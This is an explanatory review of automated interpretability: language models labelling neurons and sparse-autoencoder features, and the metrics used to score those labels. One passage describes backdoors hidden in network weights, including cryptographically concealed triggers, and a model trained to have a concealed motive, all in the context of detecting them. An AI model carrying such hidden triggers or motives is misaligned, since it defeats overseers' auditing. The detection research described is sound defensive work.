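# Automated interpretability: neural networks as explainers of other networks, and the metrics for scoring them

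## What is explained, by what, and from which data

Automated interpretability uses one neural network to explain another. The network being explained is usually a large language model, a program that predicts how a text continues and whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. Researchers can work out by hand what small parts of such a network do, but not what the whole network does. The main technique in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* can split one model's internal activity into millions of units, far more than people could label one at a time. A second network therefore labels the units or answers questions about the first network.

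Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts less weight on explaining networks completely and more on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team worries that people who read only a model's output will miss more as newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

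### Weights and activations

*How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) works through one way a language model could complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", using numbers small enough to follow by hand.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, each vector has 12,288 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector that runs through the stack the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so after any layer the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. This design, the transformer, alternates two types of layer.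 Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another's. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each position separately, and in GPT-3 they hold about two-thirds of the 175 billion weights.

Sanderson and Sun assume that directions in this space carry meaning. Call the direction for the first name Michael $M$, the one for the last name Jordan $J$, and the one for basketball $B$, and let the three be nearly perpendicular. The dot product of a direction with the stream vector $E$ is then 1 if the vector encodes that idea, and zero or less if it does not. An attention layer has already copied "Michael" over to the position of "Jordan", so the vector there encodes both names. A single neuron in the MLP computes

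$$a = \max(0,\ (M+J)\cdot E - 1)$$

and the layer adds $a \cdot B$ to the stream. For Michael Jordan the dot product is 2, so $a = 1$ and the layer writes "basketball" into the stream. For Michael Phelps the dot product is only 1, $a$ is 0, and the layer writes nothing. The same goes for Alexis Jordan. The neuron works as an AND gate on the two names.

In this example, $M+J$, the $-1$ and $B$ are weights. Training fixed them, so they are the same for every input text. The vector $E$ and the number $a$ are activations, which the network computes anew for each text. An explainer given weights has very different information from one given activations.

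### Neurons and features

Sanderson and Sun add that individual neurons in real language models very rarely stand for one clean idea like "Michael Jordan". The usual explanation is superposition. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. By one estimate, which Sanderson and Sun credit to a viewer, GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions have room for well over 40 billion directions if angles of 85 degrees are good enough. A network could therefore represent far more ideas than it has neurons, but each idea is then spread over a combination of neurons, and each neuron takes part in several unrelated ideas. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

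A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for undoing the mixture. It is a small extra network that takes an activation vector $x$, turns it into a much longer list $f$ in which nearly all entries are zero, and rebuilds $x$ from that list. In a common form,

$$f = \max(0,\ W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d,$$

and training penalises both the error in $\hat{x}$ and the total size of the entries in $f$. The second penalty forces the SAE to describe each vector with a few entries from a large dictionary. Every column of $W_d$ is a direction in activation space, and a direction used as a unit of meaning in this way is a feature. If a network spread "Michael Jordan" over forty neurons, a good SAE would have a single entry that turned on for the name. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* records how quickly the method grew: in October 2023 the company's researchers applied it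 to a one-layer transformer, and in May 2024 to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. But what comes out of an SAE is a numbered list of directions without names. Somebody, or something, still has to say what entry 48,211 stands for.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputes that neurons need untangling. It argues that the field misread its early examples of superposition, and that most neurons that seem to have several jobs started with one idea and extended to related ones. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models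 and tools, and Cammarata concedes that the new one depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". If Cammarata is right, neurons would still need labels, but explainers could work on them directly, without an SAE and its reconstruction errors.

### Who explains, and from what

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, describes how OpenAI's researchers labeled neurons in GPT-2 XL, a small language model, in 2023. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron, and GPT-4 in a separate role then used the description to predict when the neuron would fire. Later methods keep these roles even when they work quite differently. The target model is the network being explained, the explainer produces the explanation, and the scorer judges it, usually by using it to predict something about the target. A scorer may be a language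 model, a formula, or a comparison with an answer the experimenter already has.

Explainers differ most in the input they receive. The simplest input is a set of passages that strongly activate one neuron or feature. To collect them, a researcher runs the target on many texts, records the response at each token, and selects the passages with the strongest responses. OpenAI's researchers ran 50,000 passages and used the top 20. Any capable language model can serve as the explainer without further training, because the input is ordinary text with numbers attached. The explanation depends on which texts were chosen, a weakness that, as Atkinson and Feucht point out, no activation-based method can avoid. The toy neuron fires for both the basketball player Michael Jordan and the machine-learning researcher of the same name. If every passage about a Michael Jordan came from the sports pages, "the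 basketball player Michael Jordan" would fit the evidence perfectly, and nobody would discover the error until a text about the researcher appeared in the data.

An explainer can instead receive the activations themselves, from one run on one input. For example, the stream vector at "Jordan" just after the MLP has written to it contains $M$, $J$ and $B$, and a good reading of it would mention basketball although the text so far has not. Activations are attractive for safety work because they can hold something that the model has not put into words. A language model cannot read another model's vectors without preparation, so researchers train the explainer for the task. Some of these explainers answer questions about a vector, and others, the natural language autoencoders (NLAs), describe it in free text. Their output concerns one moment in one run. An activation from a sentence about Michael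 Jordan contains no evidence of what the same network would do with a sentence about Michael Phelps.

Raw weights have no such gap. The row $M+J$, the $-1$ and the column $B$ determine what the toy neuron does for every possible input, including both Jordans. But in a real network, nobody has marked which direction is $M$. A row is 12,288 unlabelled numbers, and GPT-3 has just under 50,000 such rows in each of its 96 MLPs. What a row responds to also depends on what all the earlier layers write into the stream. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. A number in a given place therefore has no fixed meaning by itself. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to diagnose networks from their weights, but those networks had about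 2,000 parameters each, and GPT-3 has nearly ninety million times as many.

The reason to bother with weights at all is the backdoor, a behaviour hidden in a network that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. Imagine that somebody adds one more neuron to the toy network. It fires when the name Michael comes with a certain nonsense string, and it writes "hockey". On ordinary text that neuron never fires, so examples of its activity do not exist, and the activations from any normal run show a zero. The weights contain it all the same. Kabra and colleagues make this their main case against relying on activations, and they cite a 2024 result that makes it sharper: an attacker can build a backdoor with cryptography so that no efficient procedure will find an input that sets it off. (Whether a weight reader could recognise a backdoor built that way is an open question too. Kabra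 and colleagues think it would take an explainer that runs parts of the target's computation.)

### The missing answer key

A program that recognises dogs in photographs is easy to grade because people can look at the photographs, but nobody has a list of what the neurons and vectors of a real language model mean. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that, because researchers do not know what an activation encodes, they cannot directly check whether an explanation of it is accurate. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted measures of faithfulness among the field's main obstacles, along with the difficulty of distinguishing an account of the real computation from an interpretation that people have imposed on it.

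Without an answer key, a reader can't tell from the text alone whether a plausible explanation is true. If the MLP in the earlier example had not yet written to the vector at "Jordan", the vector would hold the two names and nothing about sport. An explainer that picks up the names may still report "the basketball player Michael Jordan", because it is itself a language model with its own store of facts about athletes. The report would be plausible but wrong about the target, which has not yet retrieved the sport.

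Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of small image classifiers and asked which dataset each had learned from. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs in ten classes, the model answered correctly with 90% and 92% confidence. It also answered CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food. Ahmed then ran a shuffled-weight control, scrambling the numbers within each array of a CIFAR-10 network to destroy what the network had learned. The model still answered CIFAR-10, now as a best guess with 45% confidence. The original answer did rest partly on the weights, since confidence fell by half and Ahmed confirmed some of the patterns the model had cited. But an input of 32 by 32 pixels and ten outputs already suggest CIFAR-10 to anyone who knows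 the field, and the correct answers alone could not have shown how much the model relied on that hint.

Training an explainer does not remove the problem, because the training needs correct answers as well. Researchers mostly get around this with self-supervised training, which derives the answers from the data or the target model without human labels. For example, they can run the target and record what it does, or have the explainer describe a vector and test whether a second network can rebuild the vector from the description. The amount of training material is then limited mainly by the computing budget, but the training rewards only what a computer can measure. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) states that its training does not explicitly reward explanations for being faithful, or even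 readable. The explanations are informative anyway, but they contain confabulations, which are specific claims that the evidence given to the explainer does not support. One of them attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Readers can catch that error by checking the text, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch.

Researchers therefore build test cases where they already know the correct explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls for more networks with known explanations, and for stress tests that would expose convincing but false ones. The easiest case to build is an artificial unit. In an experiment described by Atkinson and Feucht, Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues wrote functions that respond to a text according to how close it is to a chosen phrase, such as "contains sarcasm",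 which serves as the correct label. Their explainer recovered 88% of the labels, and about 67% under harder conditions. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that these figures are inflated, because the example texts came from the same dataset as the phrases.

A more realistic version is the model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known hidden behaviour. Anthropic's researchers trained Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a single concealed motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and then tested whether investigators could find the motive. They call the exercise a toy and interpret its results cautiously. This caution is justified because a planted motive may leave clearer traces than one that arose by accident.

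An experimenter who knows which networks have the hidden behaviour can score a detector. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random network with the behaviour above a random one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kabra and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.93 for their weight reader on the simplest of their backdoors, but at the setting where it caught 94% of the backdoored networks, it also flagged 20% of the clean ones. If one network in a thousand had a backdoor, that setting would produce more than 200 false alarms for every backdoor it found.

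## Labelling neurons with a language model and simulating them from the label

Most work on labelling neurons builds on *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which describes OpenAI's project on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Later work uses newer models in place of both GPT-4 and GPT-2 XL, but it usually changes only one step of the pipeline.

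### The 2023 pipeline

The first step was to find text that activates each neuron. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which built on OpenAI's code, describes 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each from the target's training data. For each neuron, the explainer received the five excerpts with the highest activations. Atkinson and Feucht give different figures. The explainer, GPT-4, received the excerpts as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short phrase describing what the neuron seemed to respond to.

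The scorer, here called the simulator, then received the label and some new excerpts without their activations, and had to predict an activation from 0 to 10 for every token. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, explain how this gives a finer answer than a whole number. At each token $t$ the simulator assigns a probability $p_t(k)$ to each possible answer $k$, and the prediction is the average

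$$s_t = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k\, p_t(k).$$

If 8 and 10 each get a probability of one half, the prediction is 9.

The simulation score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\ \sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

Suppose the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 1, 9 and 0. Both lists average 2.5. Subtracting the average leaves −2.5, −2.5, 5.5 and −0.5 for the neuron and −2.5, −1.5, 6.5 and −2.5 for the simulator. The products of the paired numbers add up to 47, and the squares add up to 43 and 57, so the correlation is $r = 47/\sqrt{43 \times 57} \approx 0.95$. The simulator missed the weak response on the last token, but the score is still high because the one strong response dominates the sum. Correlation also does not depend on scale, so predictions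 of 0, 2, 18 and 0 would get the same score.

Neurons fire rarely, so a handful of random excerpts would often contain no activity to predict. The researchers therefore scored most labels on ten excerpts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random.

They also defined a stricter measure, the ablation score, which tests whether the target would still behave normally if the simulator's guesses took the neuron's place. Let $m(x)$ be the target's predictions for the next token at each position of text $x$, $m(x, s)$ the same with the neuron's activations replaced by the simulated ones, and $m(x, \mu)$ the same with the neuron stuck at its average. The score is

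$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(m(x,s),\, m(x))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(m(x,\mu),\, m(x))\big]}$$

where $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one no better than the constant average scores 0. Running the target again for every neuron is expensive, so the project mostly used correlation, which tracked the ablation score reasonably well. There was also a risk that GPT-4, in its two roles, would share a code that humans could not follow. The researchers checked whether people preferred the labels with higher scores, and they did.

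### How good the labels were

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each, or 307,200 in total. OpenAI's short announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 of them got a label scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons are not very interesting. Choi and colleagues give the average score as 0.151. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a rescaled prediction accounts for, so a label with that score accounts for about 2% of the variation in its neuron's activation on the test excerpts.

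The low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves. In one experiment, the researchers searched for easily explained directions in activation space instead of using individual neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it and simulate it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulation better, and repeated. In layer 10, these directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The search favours directions that are easy for a language model to describe, regardless of how much the target model uses them. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that GPT-4 could label a suitable unit when given one.

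More capable explainers raised the average score, though slowly, and GPT-4's labels were still worse than those of human contractors. Larger simulators also did better but didn't reach human level. Scores fell steeply as the target model grew, and OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain. If scores had kept falling, the method would have been of little use on the models people most want to understand, but later results are less discouraging. Choi and colleagues labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a target about five times larger. On a sample of 100 neurons, their labels averaged 0.61, against 0.55 for a human expert's. However, they had trained their simulator for the task. When the simulator was Llama-3.1-70B without that training, the same labels averaged 0.38. A simulation score depends on the simulator as well as the label, so it is hard to say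 how much better the labels of 2024 were than those of 2023.

Even the highest-scoring labels from 2023 were often inaccurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored 0.8 or more. They read each label as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the label covers and on nothing else. The neurons fired on 64% of the test phrases their labels covered, and the labels covered only 50% of the phrases that made the neurons fire. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not to Thursday. Within this group, labels with higher simulation scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

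Both results can hold because ten excerpts are a weak test. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts exposes the error is about 0.5%. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, gives the similar example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given the broad label "stop" would predict activation on every "stop", and its predictions would still correlate well with the real activations.

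Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the target model's output in the way their labels suggest. In one design, the target completes "The year after Y is", where Y is a year, while the experimenter replaces the activation of a neuron labelled as a year neuron with its value from a prompt about a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should change to the year after the one in the other prompt. They found little or no such effect. This is evidence against using the labels to decide which neurons to edit. It is less clear evidence against the labels themselves, since one neuron among 307,200 may have little influence even if its label describes it well.

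### Prompts and examples

OpenAI's list of tokens and activations takes about four times as many tokens as the text alone and is hard to read. Lee and colleagues compared this format with four simpler ones, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator.

| What the explainer sees | Tokens per prompt | Average score, GPT-3.5 as explainer | Average score, GPT-4 as explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
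| Every token with its activation (original) | 2,338 | 0.172 | 0.175 |
| Plain text, then a list of the most active tokens | 959 | 0.212 | 0.174 |
| Text with the most active tokens in brackets | 886 | 0.189 | 0.174 |
| Brackets and list | 1,032 | 0.207 | 0.168 |
| Brackets and list, with activation values | 1,360 | 0.197 | 0.172 |

For GPT-3.5, plain text with a list was clearly better. Five of the researchers rated the labels without knowing which prompt had produced each one, and the ratings rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. For GPT-4 the format made no significant difference, so the lasting benefit of the simpler prompts is that they cost less than half as much. Choi and colleagues, using GPT-4o-mini as the explainer, also got better scores from marked text than from token–activation pairs.

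Choi and colleagues got a larger gain by sampling many labels per neuron, varying the prompt each time, and keeping the label with the best simulation score. For one neuron, five samples scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The best label described word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while one of the others described official documentation. The returns diminish quickly with more samples, and choosing labels by score risks favouring those that suit the simulator's quirks. On new excerpts, though, the scores fell by only 0.04 on average.

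The choice of excerpts also affects label quality. In 2023 OpenAI's researchers found that strongly activating excerpts gave better labels than random ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a trade-off for SAE features. Labels based only on the strongest examples are concise and specific but miss much of the feature's activity. Labels based on a random sample of all the activating examples cover more of it but sometimes describe the strongest examples less well. Taking equal numbers from each tenth of the activation range can produce labels too broad to mean anything. Random sampling also adds noise. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that drawing a new random set of examples largely changed which features had the best simulation scores.

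### Several concepts with weights

A label that covers only a neuron's strongest activations can miss most of the neuron's effect. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They switched off one neuron at a time and recorded how much the classifier's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 images. The 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% of images accounted for 31%. Weaker activations can also correspond to a different concept. For example, neuron 136 in one of the last layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs.

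Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. An explanation $E$ is a list of concepts $c_i$ with weights $w_i$, and the simulated activation on an image $x$ is

$$s(x, E) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x),$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the image contains the concept. The explanation for the snow neuron starts with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. To find the weights, the method first estimates the probabilities for thousands of candidate words with SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. It then fits a regression that pushes most weights to zero, and finally builds up a list of at most ten concepts, adding each one only if it improves the prediction enough. A different version of SigLIP does the simulating, so that a mistake peculiar to the explainer is less likely to pass unnoticed.

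On random images, without adding extra ones that activate the neuron strongly, these explanations reached an average correlation of 0.38 for ResNet-50, twice that of the best older method. Their ablation score, which uses the classifier's error in place of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, was 0.073, compared with 0.022 for the best older method. The simulated neuron was therefore only 7% better than a constant, despite the respectable correlation. Oikarinen and Weng found that the ablation score grows roughly with the square of the correlation, so a modest correlation overstates how well a simulation based on the label could replace the neuron. These explanations are also less readable, because a list of ten weighted words is harder to remember than a phrase.

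### Labels from a feature's effect on the output

All the labels so far describe what makes a unit fire. For the toy neuron from the previous section, which responds to "Michael Jordan" and outputs "basketball", such a label would cover only the name. Some units are easier to describe by their effect on the output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* mentions a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern.

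Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two ways to label the output side. VocabProj takes the feature's direction $v_f$ and computes

$$w = W_U\, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that the target uses to turn its final stream vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and LayerNorm is the rescaling that comes just before. The explainer sees the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in $w$ and writes a label. For the toy neuron, $v_f$ is the direction $B$, and "basketball" should come out near the top. This takes one matrix multiplication and no example texts. TokenChange instead runs the target on 32 short random passages, once normally and once with the feature held at a high value, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

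Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these labels with ordinary ones using an input test and an output test. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not. The label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. In the output test, the target model wrote three sets of texts, one with the feature amplified and one for each of two other amplified features, and a judge had to pick the set that fitted the label. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

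The ordinary labels generally did better on the input test, and the output-based labels did better on the output test. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 86% of the ordinary labels passed the input test, compared with 71% of the VocabProj labels. For features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, 57% of the VocabProj labels passed the output test, compared with 49% of the ordinary labels. Combining the raw evidence or the finished labels from all the methods usually gave the best results on both tests. The input test is lenient because a neuron's average activations on two sets of sentences are rarely equal, so even an irrelevant label should pass about half the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy.

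Combining the input and output labels can also reveal what neither shows alone. One feature fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, and its connection to trade wars and bidding wars is clear only from the two together. In a sample of 100 features whose labels had passed both tests, the two labels were similar in 41 cases and had no clear relation in 13.

Output-based labelling can work even for "dead" features, which never fire on the texts that researchers have tried. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output tokens to write new prompts for 1,850 such features, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream but only 9% of those in the MLPs. Most of the successful prompts were a start marker and a single token, so earlier searches had missed some very simple triggers. However, the approach is inherently limited, because a feature that tracks a token's position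 in the text may have no vocabulary that describes it.

### What current pipelines keep

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing labelled features, now offers labelling methods that use both the text that activates a feature and the output tokens the feature promotes. One of them, *np_max-act-logits*, imitates a labelling method of Anthropic's. It gives the explainer 24 tokens of text around each peak activation, the peak token, and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. The site also offers the 2023 prompt in its original form and in a May 2025 version, *np_token-act-pair-logits*, which adds the promoted tokens and asks for shorter labels.

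Changing the explainer model can change the label a feature receives. With the original prompt, Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, GPT-4o-mini labelled one feature of Gemma 2B as discussions of "economic agreements or negotiations", while GPT-4o labelled it as "names of places or locations".

*Automating interpretability with agents* calls EleutherAI's library Delphi the current standard for labelling SAE features in bulk. EleutherAI's pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* marks the active tokens in readable text, as Lee and colleagues proposed, and lists their activations afterwards. It shows the explainer 40 examples of 32 tokens each and costs about $200 per million features. Delphi's documentation also describes an option that adds similar texts on which the feature does not activate, to discourage overly broad labels such as "stop".

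These pipelines still label each neuron with a single phrase rather than a set of weighted concepts. *NeuronScope* (2026) addresses the same problem by grouping the texts that activate a neuron by concept and writing a label for each group. Other researchers give the explainer tools to test its own labels on new inputs.

Use of the simulation score has declined the most. Choi and colleagues kept it, but they had to train a small simulator because prompting a large one for every candidate label was too slow. Delphi replaced it with detection and fuzzing, in which the scorer judges only whether a text activates the feature or whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it. An SAE feature is inactive in more than 99.99% of contexts, so EleutherAI's researchers care more about whether a label distinguishes texts that activate the feature from those that don't than about whether it predicts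 how strongly the feature activates.

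## Cheaper scores for labels and what they fail to measure

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out that a rule predicting zero when an SAE feature is off and its average active value when it is on would capture most of the feature's variation. Yes-or-no answers about whether the feature is on therefore lose little compared with simulation, and they take little enough compute that EleutherAI's researchers can test each label on many more passages, including ones that activate the feature only weakly.

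### Detection, fuzzing and surprisal

In detection, the scorer receives the label and five short passages in random order, and outputs 1 for each passage it predicts will activate the feature and 0 for each of the others. Fuzzing uses similar passages with some tokens marked. In activating passages, the marked tokens are ones where the feature fired, and in the other passages they are ones where it did not. The scorer judges whether every marked token fits the label.

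The researchers tested each label on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. With equal groups, the share of correct answers is the balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{yes} \mid \text{active}) + P(\text{no} \mid \text{inactive})\big)$$

Guessing scores 0.5 on both fuzzing and detection. For an SAE trained on Gemma 2 9B, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Labels assigned to features at random scored 0.51 on both.

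Surprisal scoring does without questions. A language model computes how probable a passage $x$ is after the label $z$, and again after a fixed placeholder $\tilde z$, "Various unrelated sentences". The difference is

$$v(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z).$$

A good label should make activating passages easier to predict, so $v$ should be higher for them than for the others. The score is the AUROC of $v$ as a detector of activating passages. Embedding scoring, a variant that takes even less compute, uses a small model to turn the label and the passages into vectors, then ranks the passages by their cosine similarity to the label.

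| Score | Scorer's answer | Input tokens per 100 passages | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Similarity of each passage to the label | 4,000 | $50 |
| Detection | Yes or no for each passage | 17,000 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Yes or no for each marked passage | 19,600 | $676 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | Activation of each token | 104,900 | $3,600 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | Activation of each token | 496,900 | $18,700 |

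All the prices except the one for embedding are for Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. The cheaper form of simulation also needs the scorer's probabilities for its prompt tokens, which providers of the best closed models don't release. Surprisal, which the comparison leaves out, requires two passes of a large model over every passage.

Detection and fuzzing are cheaper than simulation and agreed with human ratings about as well. Human raters judged on a four-point scale how well 81 labels fitted passages that activated the features. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, but only 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding. Surprisal and embedding are better suited to filtering out bad labels quickly than to comparing good ones.

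### The right word in the wrong context

Fuzzing and detection can give the same label very different scores, as they do for one feature of Gemma 2 9B. The pipeline labelled the feature "verbs that link a subject to additional information", often in a formal tone. It fires on "is" in "This is needed because Magento" and in "this is technically correct syntax". In both passages the verb follows "this", a detail missing from the label.

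The label scores 0.9 on the fuzzing test. The scorer sees the passage about Magento with "is needed" marked and correctly answers yes, because "is" links a subject to further information. In a non-activating passage, the marks are on more or less arbitrary words, most of which are not linking verbs, so the scorer correctly answers no.

The detection test omits the marks. The scorer now rejects both "this is" passages and accepts one saying that preventing larger problems "is better in the long run", on which the feature does not fire. Most English passages of this length contain a linking verb, so the label is almost no help in telling them apart. The detection score is 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. Together, the two scores show that the label describes the right kind of token but not the context in which that token activates the feature.

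A label can also score well on fuzzing without specifying which tokens activate the feature. Another feature, labelled as web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only requires telling marked links from marked non-links, while simulation requires identifying which part of the address activates the feature. Over 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing, 0.44 for detection and 0.15 for surprisal, so switching from one score to another can change how the labels rank.

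### Purity

A feature may respond to what its label says and to something else as well. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, introduced purity to catch this. A language model rates natural texts from 0 to 2 according to how clearly they express the label, and the researchers discard the texts rated 1. They sort the rest by how strongly each activates the feature and compute the average precision,

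$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the top $j$ texts that express the label, and $r_j$ is the share of all the texts expressing the label that appear among those $j$. Suppose that four texts remain, and that the strongest and the third strongest express the label. At the first text, $r$ rises from 0 to 0.5 and $p$ is 1. At the third, $r$ rises to 1 and $p$ is 2/3. The purity is $0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83$. It would be 1 if the second text had not activated the feature more strongly than the third.

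Like the other scores, purity depends on a language model's ratings. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which replaces free-text labels with a structured language, computes purity the same way.

Puri and colleagues measured the purity of the labels that Choi and colleagues wrote for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that many had high simulation scores but low purity. The tenth of labels with the highest simulation scores had lower purity than the sample as a whole. Puri and colleagues attribute this to the explainer, which Choi and colleagues had trained on labels chosen for their simulation scores.

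Purity misses some faults too. One feature in the study fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is "belt". Purity was high, presumably because the natural texts that activated the feature did mention a belt. For a companion score called clarity, a language model writes new texts from the label, and the researchers check whether these activate the feature more than random texts do. The label scored badly on clarity because ordinary sentences about belts did not activate the feature more than random texts did.

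### Labels that are too broad

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the formulas behind such scores separately from the models that supply the answers. Their example is a neuron that fires on pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron fires on the first three. A score that measures only the share of activating images the label covers rates "animal" as highly as "pet", because both labels cover all three. A score that measures only the share of covered images that activate the neuron gives "dog" full marks, although it misses the cat. Intersection over union, which divides the number of images that are both covered and activating by the number that are either, gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

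They turned the example into two sanity checks. One made a correct label too narrow by randomly removing half of the inputs it covered, and the other made it too broad by adding random inputs until it covered twice as many. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in each check, on both real networks and idealised neurons. Only five of 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall), intersection over union, and the area under the precision–recall curve. On real networks, balanced accuracy fell for only 54% of neurons when the label became too broad, and AUROC for 59%.

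This happens because the feature fires on so few passages. Suppose it fires on 100 passages in a million, and its label covers those 100 and 100 others. The label is wrong about half the passages it covers, and its F1 score is 0.67. But it is right about 999,800 of the 999,900 inactive passages, so its balanced accuracy is 0.99995. A detection test that samples 100 inactive passages at random would have only about a 1% chance of including one that exposes the error.

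Simulation scores have the same weakness when half the test passages are the most strongly activating ones. Correlation passed both checks on a uniform sample but failed the check for broad labels on this mixture. Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how well each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, using neurons whose concepts they knew. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with the mixture.

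One fix is to choose harder negatives. Huang and colleagues, who found low precision and recall when they tested the 2023 neuron labels, had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that each label covered and put them into sentences. The label "years 2000 and 2001" was therefore tested on sentences containing "2001", however rare they were in ordinary text. Sentences generated from a label can't show what it leaves out, so Huang and colleagues also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them. EleutherAI's researchers suggest drawing negatives from passages that activate a different feature whose direction is close to that of the feature being tested. They cite earlier work in which many labels could not be used to tell such features apart.

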